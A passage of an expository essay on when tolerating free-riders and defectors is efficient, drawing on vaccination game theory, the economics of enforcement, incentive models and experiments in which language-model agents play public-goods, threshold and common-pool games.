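These free-riders reduce the total harm to the group. Suppose being vaccinated does a tenth as much harm as catching the disease. (The figure is far lower for most vaccines in use, but a large one is easier to follow.) If an infection counts as 1 unit of harm, vaccinating everybody does 0.1 units of harm per person. Vaccinating exactly 75% does only 0.075 units per person and still prevents lasting spread of the disease. Vaccinating more people than that is over-cooperation, because it adds harm without preventing any.

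But self-interested people won't reach 75% vaccination. In the standard model of a disease that is always present, if a fraction v of people is vaccinated at birth, the chance that an unvaccinated person ever catches it is 1 − 1/[R₀(1 − v)].

| Share vaccinated | Chance of infection if unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 74% | 4% |
| 75% | 0% |

At 74% coverage, an unvaccinated person faces a 4% chance of an infection with a harm of 1, while the vaccine carries a certain harm of 0.1, so that person does better to stay unvaccinated. Coverage settles at 72%, where the chance of infection is 10% and the expected harm is the same either way. A safer vaccine would bring coverage closer to 75%, but never all the way there if the vaccine carried any risk. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (2004) concludes from similar reasoning that self-interest might keep people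 from ever eradicating a vaccine-preventable disease.

The shortfall of three percentage points eliminates everything that the abstainers had saved the population. At 72%, everyone bears an expected harm of 0.1, from either the vaccine or the disease, the same as if everyone were vaccinated. This is the same tie as in Rogers's paradox. With a perfect vaccine, a vaccinated person's expected harm is the same whatever others do. If the vaccine sometimes fails, vaccinated people's protection also depends on others being vaccinated, and the stable mix is then worse than universal vaccination.

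Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, combined game theory with an epidemic model to study preparations for a bioterrorist attack. They found that voluntary vaccination would probably fall short of the best level for the group, and that the shortfall would substantially increase expected deaths.

People act on the risk they perceive, which can change quickly. If a scare convinces them that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease, self-interested uptake falls to zero. The fall is larger for more infectious diseases, because uptake starts higher. According to *Vaccination and the theory of games*, restoring the old level of coverage is relatively difficult, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer.

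Of the human cases here, vaccination provides the clearest argument that the best mix includes free-riders, but the argument comes from a model that leaves out some reasons to aim higher than 75%. Unvaccinated people often live near each other, so a disease can spread in one town even when national coverage is above the threshold. A population exactly at the threshold also falls below it if a few more people abstain. It also matters who abstains. If the vaccine is riskier for some people than for others, the population gains most by reserving the unvaccinated quarter for those at higher risk, but free choice may fill much of it with people who merely dislike needles.

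### When others follow the free-rider

These calculations assume that a free-rider withholds only its own contribution. It does more damage if others see it and stop contributing too. Suppose 60 of the 100 assistants are maintaining the shared index, which needs 50, so ten can stop without harm. If each assistant that stops on its own initiative leads one other to stop, only five can do so before the index is at its minimum.

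Experimental evidence suggests that people follow the example of free-riders. Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, cite evidence that a few uncooperative members influence a group more than the same number of cooperative ones. They ran two studies to test how the number of likely "bad apples" in a group affects a person's willingness to cooperate, and whether the threat of exclusion makes a difference.

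Kerr and colleagues found that the threat of exclusion was enough to stop people from copying a few free-riders, but not when there were many, such as a majority. The threat may also work better in smaller groups. A group that could manage without the contributions of a few members may therefore still need some way to stop the rest from copying them, though excluding people has its own drawbacks.

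The hunting groups seem to contradict this. Their members learned after every trial how many people had voted, and nobody could exclude anyone, yet contributions fell only slightly. Different payoffs may explain this. Kerr and colleagues studied social dilemmas, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. In the hunting game, a member had a selfish reason to contribute if nobody else did, so free-riding could not be the best choice for everyone at once. That would limit how far free-riding spread, but it would not have kept three members contributing, since only one had a selfish reason to.

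Kameda and colleagues did not vary the number of free-riders in a group, so their results can't show whether some members would have contributed more with fewer free-riders present. A test would place different numbers of committed free-riders in otherwise similar groups and compare how much the remaining members contribute. It would also have to vary whether members could see who was free-riding. Gnutella users couldn't easily tell who was downloading without sharing, so they were less likely to follow a free-rider's example than members of a committee of six would be.

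## What it costs to remove the last defectors

Some defectors, like the bus company's fare-dodgers, do only harm, but removing them would cost more than the damage they do. The argument for tolerating them comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. An official commission had put the cost of crime in the United States in 1965 at about $15 billion. Governments and private citizens spent another $6 billion fighting it. Spending more on police reduces the losses from crime but adds to the cost of fighting it, so Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimizes the total loss.

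Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, states that a society should therefore increase spending on enforcement until the last unit spent does only as much good by preventing harm as it would do elsewhere. With enough officers, the police could identify almost every speeding car, but long before that point the extra officers would be more useful doing other work.

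Suppose a group has d defectors left. Each does 10 units of harm, and keeping the number down to d takes 90/d units of enforcement.

| Defectors left | Harm | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Going from four defectors to three takes 7.5 more units of enforcement and prevents 10 units of harm. Going from three to two also prevents 10 units of harm but takes 15 more units of enforcement, so the group should stop at three. Going down to one would leave the group as badly off as if it had left nine.

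If each defector does h units of harm, and keeping the number of defectors down to d takes enforcement equivalent to k/d units of harm, then the total loss is hd + k/d, which is smallest when d = √(k/h). With h fixed, k therefore has to fall to a quarter of its value before it is worth halving the number of defectors.

Stigler argues that a society can't avoid the expense of catching the last offenders just by raising its fines. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a certain fine of $100, so higher fines could in principle replace most of the police. But penalties also have to give people a reason not to do something worse. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Small offences therefore need small penalties, which deter only if the chance of detection is high, and a high chance of detection is expensive.

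Mookherjee and Png (1994) analysed an authority that monitors every level of an activity at the same rate but can choose which levels to prosecute. They concluded that the authority should legalise some range of very minor acts. On this reasoning, a population should tolerate the defectors that do the least harm.

### Models that subtract the cost of incentives

Becker and Stigler wrote about people who weigh gains against penalties, and in 2024 Han, Duong and Perc did similar accounting for populations that learn by imitation. They modelled 50 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Either the agents or an outside institution could pay to reward cooperators or punish defectors. The incentives that produced the most cooperation often did not produce the most welfare. Welfare peaked at a cooperation frequency of about 0.5 in some cases and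 about 0.8 in others.

Punishment can raise cooperation but lower welfare because both the punisher and the defector lose by it. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that can be used to calculate the size of this effect. With the payoffs above and 50 agents, an incentive of 1.04 units exactly cancels the advantage of defecting. The table shows the population's total payoff, net of the institution's spending, under a punishment and a reward of that size. The institution spends one unit for each unit it takes from a defector, and 80% of what it spends on rewards reaches the cooperators.

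| Cooperators out of 50 | No incentive | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | −27 | 18.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 19.2 | 29.6 |
| 45 | 45 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 37 |

Punishment greatly reduces welfare when half the population defects, but it uses no resources once everyone cooperates, because there is nobody to punish. Rewards use the most resources when everyone cooperates, because the institution has to keep rewarding every cooperator. Punishment therefore lowers welfare at first, and whether it raises welfare overall depends on how fast the population reaches full cooperation and how long it stays there.

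Nguyen and colleagues proved that the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. With the same payoffs, a population of 100 and rewards that are 80% efficient, that amount is 1.28 per cooperator. If agents give little weight to payoffs when they choose whom to imitate, incentives hardly affect them, and the best reward is zero. Once they give payoffs enough weight, the best reward jumps to near 1.28.

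The best amount of punishment was often zero. Finding an exception required making the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost. By the paper's formula, rewards give higher welfare than equally efficient punishments in a population of 100, even if only 9% of the spending on rewards reaches the cooperators.

These results depend heavily on how the model adds up welfare. It sums welfare over every step in which the population is mixed, and stops when everyone cooperates or everyone defects. It therefore leaves out periods of full cooperation, when punishment costs nothing and rewards cost the most.

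The score also favours populations that take a long time to settle. Suppose 100 agents respond very strongly to payoffs. The formulas imply that a mixed population lasts about 1,035 steps on average if the two strategies earn the same, and about 568 if cooperators earn more. The second case has slightly more cooperators on average, 54 against 50, but the first gets the higher score because there are more steps to add up. An institution whose population will outlast the transition has no reason to prefer the first case.

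In this model, new strategies appear so rarely that nearly everyone does the same thing nearly all of the time. A cooperation frequency of 0.8 therefore means that the whole population cooperates 80% of the time and defects the rest of the time. If Han and colleagues' frequencies mean the same, their peaks show that preventing every collapse of cooperation can be too expensive. They don't show that converting the last fifth of a population is too expensive.

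The review *Cooperation versus social welfare* extends the accounting beyond reward and punishment to other mechanisms, among them reciprocity and optional participation.

Maximising welfare can mean spending more than high cooperation requires. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent plays with its four neighbours and then copies whichever of them earned most. An institution pays cooperators that have fewer than three cooperating neighbours. The cheapest way to get more than 90% of the agents to cooperate was to pay about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at about 3.0.

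The gap is less surprising given that this model by default treats a reward as a transfer, so the institution's spending doesn't reduce welfare. On the grid, paying every cooperator whenever cooperation across the population fell below a threshold worked only if the threshold was very close to full cooperation. Paying according to the neighbourhood cost less, because the institution could use the defectors' locations to direct money to the cooperators near them.

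### Administrative costs

An institution usually has to find out who is cooperating, and it makes mistakes. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that taxes agents' income and pays a bonus to agents it identifies as cooperators. In each round, every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with four others, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The government's budget also covers the administrative costs of identifying cooperators and repairing the damage that defectors do.

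If the government judges agents correctly with probability p, a cooperator gets the bonus with probability p and a defector gets it with probability 1 − p. Cooperating therefore raises an agent's expected bonus by only 2p − 1 times the bonus. At 90% accuracy that is 80% of the bonus, and at 75% accuracy it is half. A less accurate government has to offer a larger bonus.

Vaccario and colleagues assume that identifying agents with accuracy p costs ln(p/(1 − p)) per agent, apart from a scaling factor, so random guessing is free and perfect accuracy is infinitely expensive. Their equations give the following figures for a tax rate of 40%, if the money for identification comes from outside the bonus budget and repairing damage costs nothing.

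| Accuracy | Identification cost per agent | Share cooperating | Average payoff | Payoff minus identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 50% | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 70% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 76% | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 83% | 11.2 | 6.6 |

Taxes and bonuses move income between agents without changing the average. Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% costs 0.6 units per agent and brings in 1.4, while raising it from 90% to 99% costs 2.4 and brings in 0.4. Of these four options, the government does best with 85% accuracy, which leaves 30% of the population defecting. Defectors do no good in this game, where full cooperation would give everyone 12 units.

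That 30% figure depends on the tax rate and the cost formula, so it doesn't generalize. The overall pattern is more likely to hold under other assumptions. Each improvement in accuracy is harder to get than the last and brings in fewer new cooperators.

The population in this model cannot reach full cooperation at any accuracy, because agents sometimes choose the option that earns them less. The bonus needed to offset these errors grows without limit as cooperation approaches 100%. At 90% accuracy and the error rate used for the table, the government would have to pay a bonus of 12.2 to sustain 90% cooperation, 15.7 for 99% and 18.6 for 99.9%. Agents that never made such errors would need a bonus of at most 10. Software agents may respond to incentives more consistently than people do, which would make this problem smaller for them.

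When a government identifies cooperators and pays their bonuses from the same budget, pursuing the last defectors can end cooperation altogether. Vaccario and colleagues tried a policy of raising the accuracy of identification whenever cooperation was below its target. Even with the target set at the best achievable level, most of the runs they show ended with no cooperation, because the government had spent so much on finding cooperators that it could no longer pay them enough. A policy of moving to the best accuracy and staying there reached the optimum if enough agents were cooperating at the start.

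Their optimum is the highest level of cooperation that the government can afford. They maximise the payoffs from the games without subtracting the administrative costs. When those costs are subtracted, as in the table, welfare is highest at a somewhat lower level of accuracy and cooperation.

### Punishment among people

In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) tested whether punishment increases earnings by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs in the laboratory. In some sessions, players could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most punished the least.

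That last finding doesn't prove that punishing lowered people's earnings, because someone who keeps meeting defectors has more occasion to punish and would have earned less anyway. The lack of any gain in average earnings is better evidence, because it comes from comparing sessions with and without the option to punish.

The length of the games helps explain this. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another, so a pair could expect three more rounds on average. Each act of punishment destroyed 5 units. A partner who switched from defecting to cooperating added 1 unit per round to the pair's total in one version of the game and 2 in the other, or 3 and 6 units over the expected remainder. Even if every punishment had reformed the partner, the pair would have lost 2 units on average in the first version and gained only 1 in the second.

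In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) had groups play a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without the chance to punish. The chance to punish made groups better off over 50 rounds but not over 10, because in the longer game cooperation stayed high and members seldom had to punish anyone once the threat was established.

This fits the earlier table, in which punishment lowers payoffs only until the population reaches full cooperation. It also counts against the conclusion that the best level of punishment is usually zero, which comes from a measure that leaves out payoffs after that point. The payoffs lost to punishment are a weak reason for tolerating defectors when the same agents will deal with each other for a long time.

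These experiments don't measure the cost of monitoring, because the players could see what everyone had done without paying. In the models of Becker and of Vaccario and colleagues, monitoring is a large part of the expense, and it continues even when there is nobody left to punish.

### How to count a penalty

So far penalties have counted as losses, but a fine moves money from the defector to whoever collects it. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 model treats a reward as a transfer if nothing is lost on the way, yet it counts everything taken from a defector as a loss to the population. This biases the comparison in favour of rewards. If the institution in the earlier example gave the fines back to the population, the total with 25 cooperators would be −1 instead of −27.

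Becker notes that theft also looks like a transfer, since the thief gains what the victim loses. He still counts it as a cost, arguing that thieves use up time and equipment worth about as much as they steal. Fines can likewise use up resources if defectors spend them on avoiding the fines. Some penalties transfer nothing, since nobody gains the years that a prisoner loses or the work that a suspended software agent would have done for its user.

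Becker and Stigler disagree about whether the defector's own gain should count. Becker subtracts it from the harm. By his reasoning, an offence that brings the offender 30 units and does 20 units of harm to others raises total welfare, and society shouldn't stop it even if enforcement were free. Stigler rejects this because he sees no evidence that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

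AI agents add a further reason for doubt, because an agent's payoff may be only a number that its developers use to train it or compare it with others. If so, a fine on the agent takes nothing from anyone, and its gains from defecting benefit no one.

Both objections change the best number of defectors in the example at the start of this section. Suppose each defector there took 20 units from the others and kept 10, which is why the net harm was 10. Suppose also that fines made up two-thirds of the enforcement cost and monitoring made up the rest.

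| What counts | Total loss with d defectors | Best d |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs, with fines as losses | 10d + 90/d | 3 |
| All payoffs, with fines as transfers | 10d + 30/d | 2 |
| Only the payoffs of others | 20d + 30/d | 1 |

Each objection makes it worth removing one more defector. Neither gets the group to zero, because monitoring uses up real resources whoever's payoffs count.

The objection about AI agents holds only for some of them. Each assistant on the shared index works for a user, who is worse off if the operator fines or suspends it. That user's loss counts even if the assistant's does not, and the user may not have known that the assistant was defecting. Over-cooperation can still be wasteful if somebody pays for the computing time the agents spend on upkeep, even if the agents' own payoffs don't matter to anyone.

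### When monitoring is cheap

Becker observed that enforcement is cheaper where technology is more advanced, with examples including fingerprinting, wiretapping and computer control. For software agents, a program that reads every log might do the work of many inspectors for a small fraction of the cost.

If the enforcement loss in the original example were a hundredth as large, the total loss would be 10d + 0.9/d. One defector would then be better than two, with a total loss of 10.9. The optimum under this formula is never zero defectors, because the formula assumes that the enforcement loss grows without limit as d approaches zero. That assumption may be wrong for a closed system, where an operator with 100 agents can check all of them with finite effort. If one full check per round removes every defector, it is worth running even when only one is left, as long as the loss from checking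 is less than 0.1 units per agent.

Checking also burdens the agents being checked, and the monitor's own budget doesn't include that burden. Stigler complains that enforcement agencies don't fully account for the costs they impose on the people they regulate. If keeping logs for the monitor slows each of the 100 agents enough to lose 0.2 units a round, the group loses 20 units a round, twice the harm that the last defector does.

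Mistakes also matter more as defectors become rare. Suppose the check wrongly flags 1% of cooperators, and the group loses 10 units each time a cooperator is suspended. In a population of 100, the check suspends about one cooperator per round, so it does as much harm as a single remaining defector. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the loss falls to about 1 unit and the check is worth running again. Stigler adds that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence, because people gain less from obeying a rule if they may be punished anyway. In Vaccario and colleagues' model, the factor 2p − 1 similarly weakens the incentive that bonuses provide.

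Even a cheap and accurate monitor will find some defectors much sooner than others. Stigler points out that the chance of at least one conviction rises with the number of offences. If a monitor detects a tenth of all defections, an agent that defects 20 times has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, while an agent that defects once will probably escape. The remaining defectors will tend to be those that defect rarely, which limits the harm they do, or those that the monitor is bad at recognising. Running the same check more often would eventually catch the rare defectors. Catching the ones it is bad at recognising may take a different check, and the low price of the existing check is a poor guide to what that would cost.

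## AI agents in public-goods and threshold games

When a group already has more cooperators than it needs, turning the remaining defectors into cooperators wastes effort, even if enforcement is free. The shared index was an invented example. Willis and colleagues tested whether language models waste effort in the same way.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each wrote strategies for repeated games. The instructions asked for either a "collective" strategy, described as altruistic or prosocial, for example, or a "selfish" one, described as opportunistic or self-interested, for example. The model described its strategy in English and then turned the description into a short program. These programs played the games, which made large groups practical. Groups had 4, 16, 64 or 256 members and played for 20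 rounds. After each round, a program received the number of other members that had cooperated, but not their identities.

Two of the three games were the public goods game and the threshold game behind the shared index, with the threshold set at half the group. The third was a common-pool game about a resource that grows back, such as a forest. The stock starts at four units per player. In the first round, a restrained player takes two units and a greedy one takes four. The stock grows back completely if everyone is restrained, since half of it remains, but it is gone for good if everyone is greedy.

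Programs written under a selfish instruction don't always defect. Willis and colleagues ran every program against every possible record of cooperation by three opponents over seven rounds. In the threshold game, programs written under a collective instruction contributed 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and those written under a selfish instruction contributed 19% to 24% of the time.

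### Too many contributors

Willis and colleagues combined each model's collective and selfish programs in every proportion to find the best mix. In the threshold game, welfare was highest when about half of the programs were collective, and groups with more than that cooperated too much. Claude's groups needed only about 40% collective programs to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

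Willis and colleagues score welfare on a scale from 0%, the worst total the game allows, to 100%, the best. Under their payoffs, a group of 64 in the threshold game scores only 75% if everyone contributes in every round, because the contributions of 32 agents add nothing.

In the other two games, selfish programs brought no such gain. Every contribution to the public good raises the group's total, and greed in the common-pool game leaves less to harvest later. Greed helps in that game only in the last round, when no future harvest remains to protect, and then everyone should be greedy.

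The harm from selfish programs depended on the model. Gemini's groups did well in the public goods game even when every program was selfish, apparently because many of these programs cooperated in the first round. GPT's all-selfish groups earned close to the minimum. GPT's most typical selfish program for this game defects in the first round, and defects permanently once fewer than half of the others have cooperated in two consecutive rounds, so a group of these programs never starts to cooperate.

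The best mix of programs in the threshold game includes selfish ones, but they help only because the collective programs contribute too readily. This resembles the yeast that kept making an enzyme after the sucrose was gone, except that the programs had the information they needed, namely the threshold and how many others had contributed in the last round.

A better collective strategy would use that information. Suppose 70 of 100 assistants are working on the shared index, which needs 50. If each of the 70 drops out with probability 1/7, about 60 will remain, and the chance that fewer than 50 remain is less than one in a thousand. The group would save half of the surplus work without needing any selfish members. It could repeat the step more cautiously as it approached the threshold.

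### What happens when users imitate each other

The experimenters chose the mix in those tests, but Willis and colleagues then let it change. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. The users' programs played in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. After each set of games, users could copy another user's model and attitude based on payoffs. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

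| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated in all three games when groups had 64 members. The welfare scores are hard to compare because zero means something different in each game. In the public goods game, zero is universal defection, so the population's score of 4% means that almost nobody cooperated. In the threshold game, zero is having one contributor too few, and universal defection scores 24%. The population scored 23%, slightly worse than if nobody had contributed, because the few remaining contributions produced no benefit. In the common-pool game, the population's score of 15% corresponds to about 10 units per player over the whole game, out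 of a possible 42.

The threshold game can show both a gain from defectors and a collapse. The gain appears when experimenters compare fixed mixes of contributors and non-contributors. The collapse appears when agents copy those who earn more. Non-contributors earn more than the contributors in their group whatever the mix, as they did on the shared index, so contributions keep falling even after the population reaches the best mix.

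Over-cooperation may even speed up the decline. Willis and colleagues point out that when a group has more contributors than it needs, a program willing to defect earns more without endangering the threshold. The first users who switch to such a program raise the group's welfare, and their earnings attract imitators. By the time the surplus is gone, users are already copying the defectors.

Small groups did better, but not well enough to support tolerating defectors. If every program had cooperated in every round, groups of four would have scored 100% in the public goods game, 71% in the threshold game and 95% in the common-pool game. The evolved populations scored lower in all three games. Even in the threshold game, where the best mix contains defectors, imitation produced a mix that did worse than full cooperation.

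Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. In groups of four, chance sometimes puts collective programs together, and these groups can earn enough for other users to copy them. But the results hardly changed when each program played 16 games instead of 4 before anyone copied, which should have reduced the role of chance. Each program's influence on its group may matter more. One program is a quarter of a group of four, so its cooperation is more likely to keep conditional cooperators cooperating.

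The strength of imitation made a bigger difference. When users responded four times as strongly to differences in payoff, welfare in the public goods game with groups of 64 fell to 1%. When they responded a quarter as strongly, it rose to 19%. Stronger imitation helped in one case, the common-pool game with groups of four. Only 12% of users there were still collective, but welfare reached 94% because 87% of users had Gemini's selfish programs, which managed the stock well in small groups. The number of agents with selfish instructions was therefore a poor guide to that population's welfare.

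In experiments of this kind, a bias in how new strategies arise can look like an effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes this weakness in an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among agents built on GPT-4o. New agents there wrote their own strategies after taking advice from survivors, so the model's tendencies could have caused the trend. The simulations by Willis and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their random switches go from selfish to collective as readily as the other way. Without selection, about half of the users would have been collective.

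### Paying when there is nothing to protect

The programs in those simulations couldn't change once written. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had models make a new decision in every round of a game where the value of contributing could be high, low or zero.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Players keep an average of 20 units each if the group contributes exactly 120, and an expected 40(1 − p) each if it contributes nothing. The target is therefore worth reaching only when p is above one half, and below that the group does best if nobody contributes.

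Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each from a different provider. They first filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1. Perfect play would have earned an average of 25.5 units per seat.

| Model | Units paid per seat at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Expected payoff per seat | Attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
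| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

Grok's groups reached the target in every game but lost 80% of what they could have earned. The pool was usually full by about the seventh round, and each agent then contributed another 13 units on average. These groups would rank at the top if judged by how often they succeeded or how much they contributed.

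Qwen's groups had the opposite problem. Nearly every agent contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Every group would have reached the target if its members had contributed as much in the final round as in the ninth.

Gemini's seats almost always contributed 20 units, whatever the risk, which is perfect play when the risk is high and a large waste when it is low. Caution could explain contributing at low risk, since a very cautious player might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, which caution can't explain. Those contributions protected nobody, so they don't count as cooperation.

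The prompt might have encouraged models to pay at zero risk, because it called the pool a "climate account" and told players that the group must reach its target. Huynh and colleagues replaced this language with neutral wording, and most models still paid at zero risk. When they added a statement that only the players' own final cash mattered, Claude's payments at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, while Grok's hardly changed. Even with this statement, Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units when the risk was only 10%.

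Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models which plan would pay more on average, contributing a fair share or contributing nothing. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but in the game they contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will stop contributing once it can work out that its contribution is useless.

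### When the surplus is a safety margin

At high risk, Gemini's groups were the most efficient of the five because they contributed exactly 120, but this left them no margin for a shortfall. Huynh and colleagues put pairs of models in the same group and found that a single unreliable partner often made such a group fail.

| Model | Target reached with all six seats | Target reached with five seats and one Qwen |
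|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Before the last round, a group whose players have each contributed exactly their share has 108 units in the pool and needs 2 more from each of the six players to reach the threshold of 120. Qwen contributed nothing in that position 92% of the time, which left the pool at 118. The six players then have 122 units left between them, but if the risk of losing everything is 0.9, they can expect to keep only 12.2. If Qwen had contributed its 2 units, they would have kept 120 for certain. Withholding those units also reduced Qwen's own expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2.

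Claude's and Grok's groups made up for the same partner's shortfall because their members contributed more than their share. In groups made up only of Claude, each player contributed about 21 units, so the pool finished several units above the target. When the risk was high enough to make the target worth reaching, Claude's groups lost 3% to 8% of the attainable payoff to this surplus, while Grok's groups lost 68% to nearly 100%. Four Grok players would typically have reached the target without the other two.

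Whether an extra contribution is worthwhile therefore depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a group facing a risk of 0.9 plans to contribute 122 units instead of the required 120. If everyone contributes as planned, the extra 2 units are wasted. If one seat withholds 2 units, the group still reaches the target, and the margin saves it about 108 units. The margin is worth having if such a shortfall happens in more than about one game in 55. One Qwen seat would cause a shortfall far more often, while six Gemini seats should almost never cause one.

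The chance that helpers fail changes how to read the result that half a group is enough in the threshold game. A fifty-first helper on the shared index adds nothing if the other 50 are certain to contribute. If each of them has a small chance of failing, the fifty-first may be very valuable, because it can replace one that fails. A system with surplus cooperators can tolerate some defectors, but if the operator tolerates them until the surplus is gone, no spare helpers remain to cover failures.

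A group's margin can also shrink when other agents notice it and contribute less. As the number of Grok agents in its group rose from one to five, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contributions from 18.7 units to 10.5. It contributed less from the start of the game, while Claude and Gemini mostly waited until the pool was full before they stopped. These groups usually had enough to spare. But groups of five GPT agents and one Grok succeeded in only 77% of games, about the same as groups of six GPT agents, so Grok's large contributions didn't make the group more reliable.

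### Which model selection favours

Whoever contributes the margin also earns less than the other players. All six players share the same pool and the same risk of catastrophe, so a player who contributes less always has a higher expected payoff, unless the catastrophe is certain. Grok earned less than every other model it played with, by up to 14.5 units per seat.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would become most common if agents copied whoever earned more. The answer depended on the size of the population. In a population of six agents who all played together, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting population would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone chose a model at random. In a population of 30 agents who formed groups at random, selection favoured Qwen at low risk and Gemini at moderate and high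 risk.

A rough calculation shows why the size matters. If one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents, the risk is 0.9, and tables with one Qwen agent succeed in 11 of 30 games, then the Qwen agent's expected payoff is about 8.7 units. The expected payoff for each Gemini agent at its table is about 8.6.

In a population of six, every Gemini agent plays in Qwen's group, so Qwen earns more than they do. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent meets Qwen only about one time in six and otherwise earns 20, so it averages about 18. Qwen still harms every group it joins, but most Gemini agents are now in other groups. On these figures, adding a seventh agent is enough to put Gemini ahead, and Huynh and colleagues found that the switch came at seven or eight.

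Willis and colleagues found that cooperation did worse at larger scale, but they enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. In a large group, each agent has little influence on the group's success, which weakens cooperation. Having many separate groups helps cooperation because agents that ruin their own group then have to compete with agents from groups that did well. For someone running 600 agents, a hundred small teams should be safer than one large pool, provided the teams succeed or fail separately.

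Which models won is less certain than this general point. Huynh and colleagues found that the winners changed when selection was weak or when one of the candidate models was missing. They also calculated the evolution from payoffs measured in ten games for each combination of seats and risk, rather than running it with live agents.

Selection between whole groups may help further. *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026), cited by Huynh and colleagues, evolved the agents' prompts. The prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. An operator who rewards the best team instead of the best agent would be applying the same idea.

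### Other mixed populations

There is some evidence that agents over-cooperate in games without a fixed threshold. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that fish from a shared lake, eat a fixed amount each round and starve if they run out. The agents could punish each other, copy successful peers and vote on a common rule. Nobody told them how their catch would affect the fish stock.

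Agents can fish too little in such a lake. The fish stock grows fastest at half the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100 and the growth rate is 0.6, a stock of 50 adds 15 fish before the next round, while a stock of 90 adds only 5.4. Agents that leave too many fish catch less now and gain little extra later.

Gupta and colleagues first used simple rule-following agents. Altruistic groups lasted longest when fish grew back slowly, but groups that were half altruistic and half selfish lasted longest when fish grew back quickly. They attribute this to the greater initial variety in mixed groups, which lets agents find a good level of fishing sooner by imitation. If so, the selfish agents help by providing alternatives, and a few altruists that experimented with larger catches might help just as much.

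The mixed groups' advantage did not carry over reliably to language models, possibly because these agents didn't copy strategies directly and tended to stick to their initial attitude. With fast-growing fish, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, and some altruistic groups starved even though the fish stock was healthy. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while the share of altruists explained only 2%. Survival is also an imperfect measure of welfare, because a run ended as soon as one agent starved, however well the others were doing.

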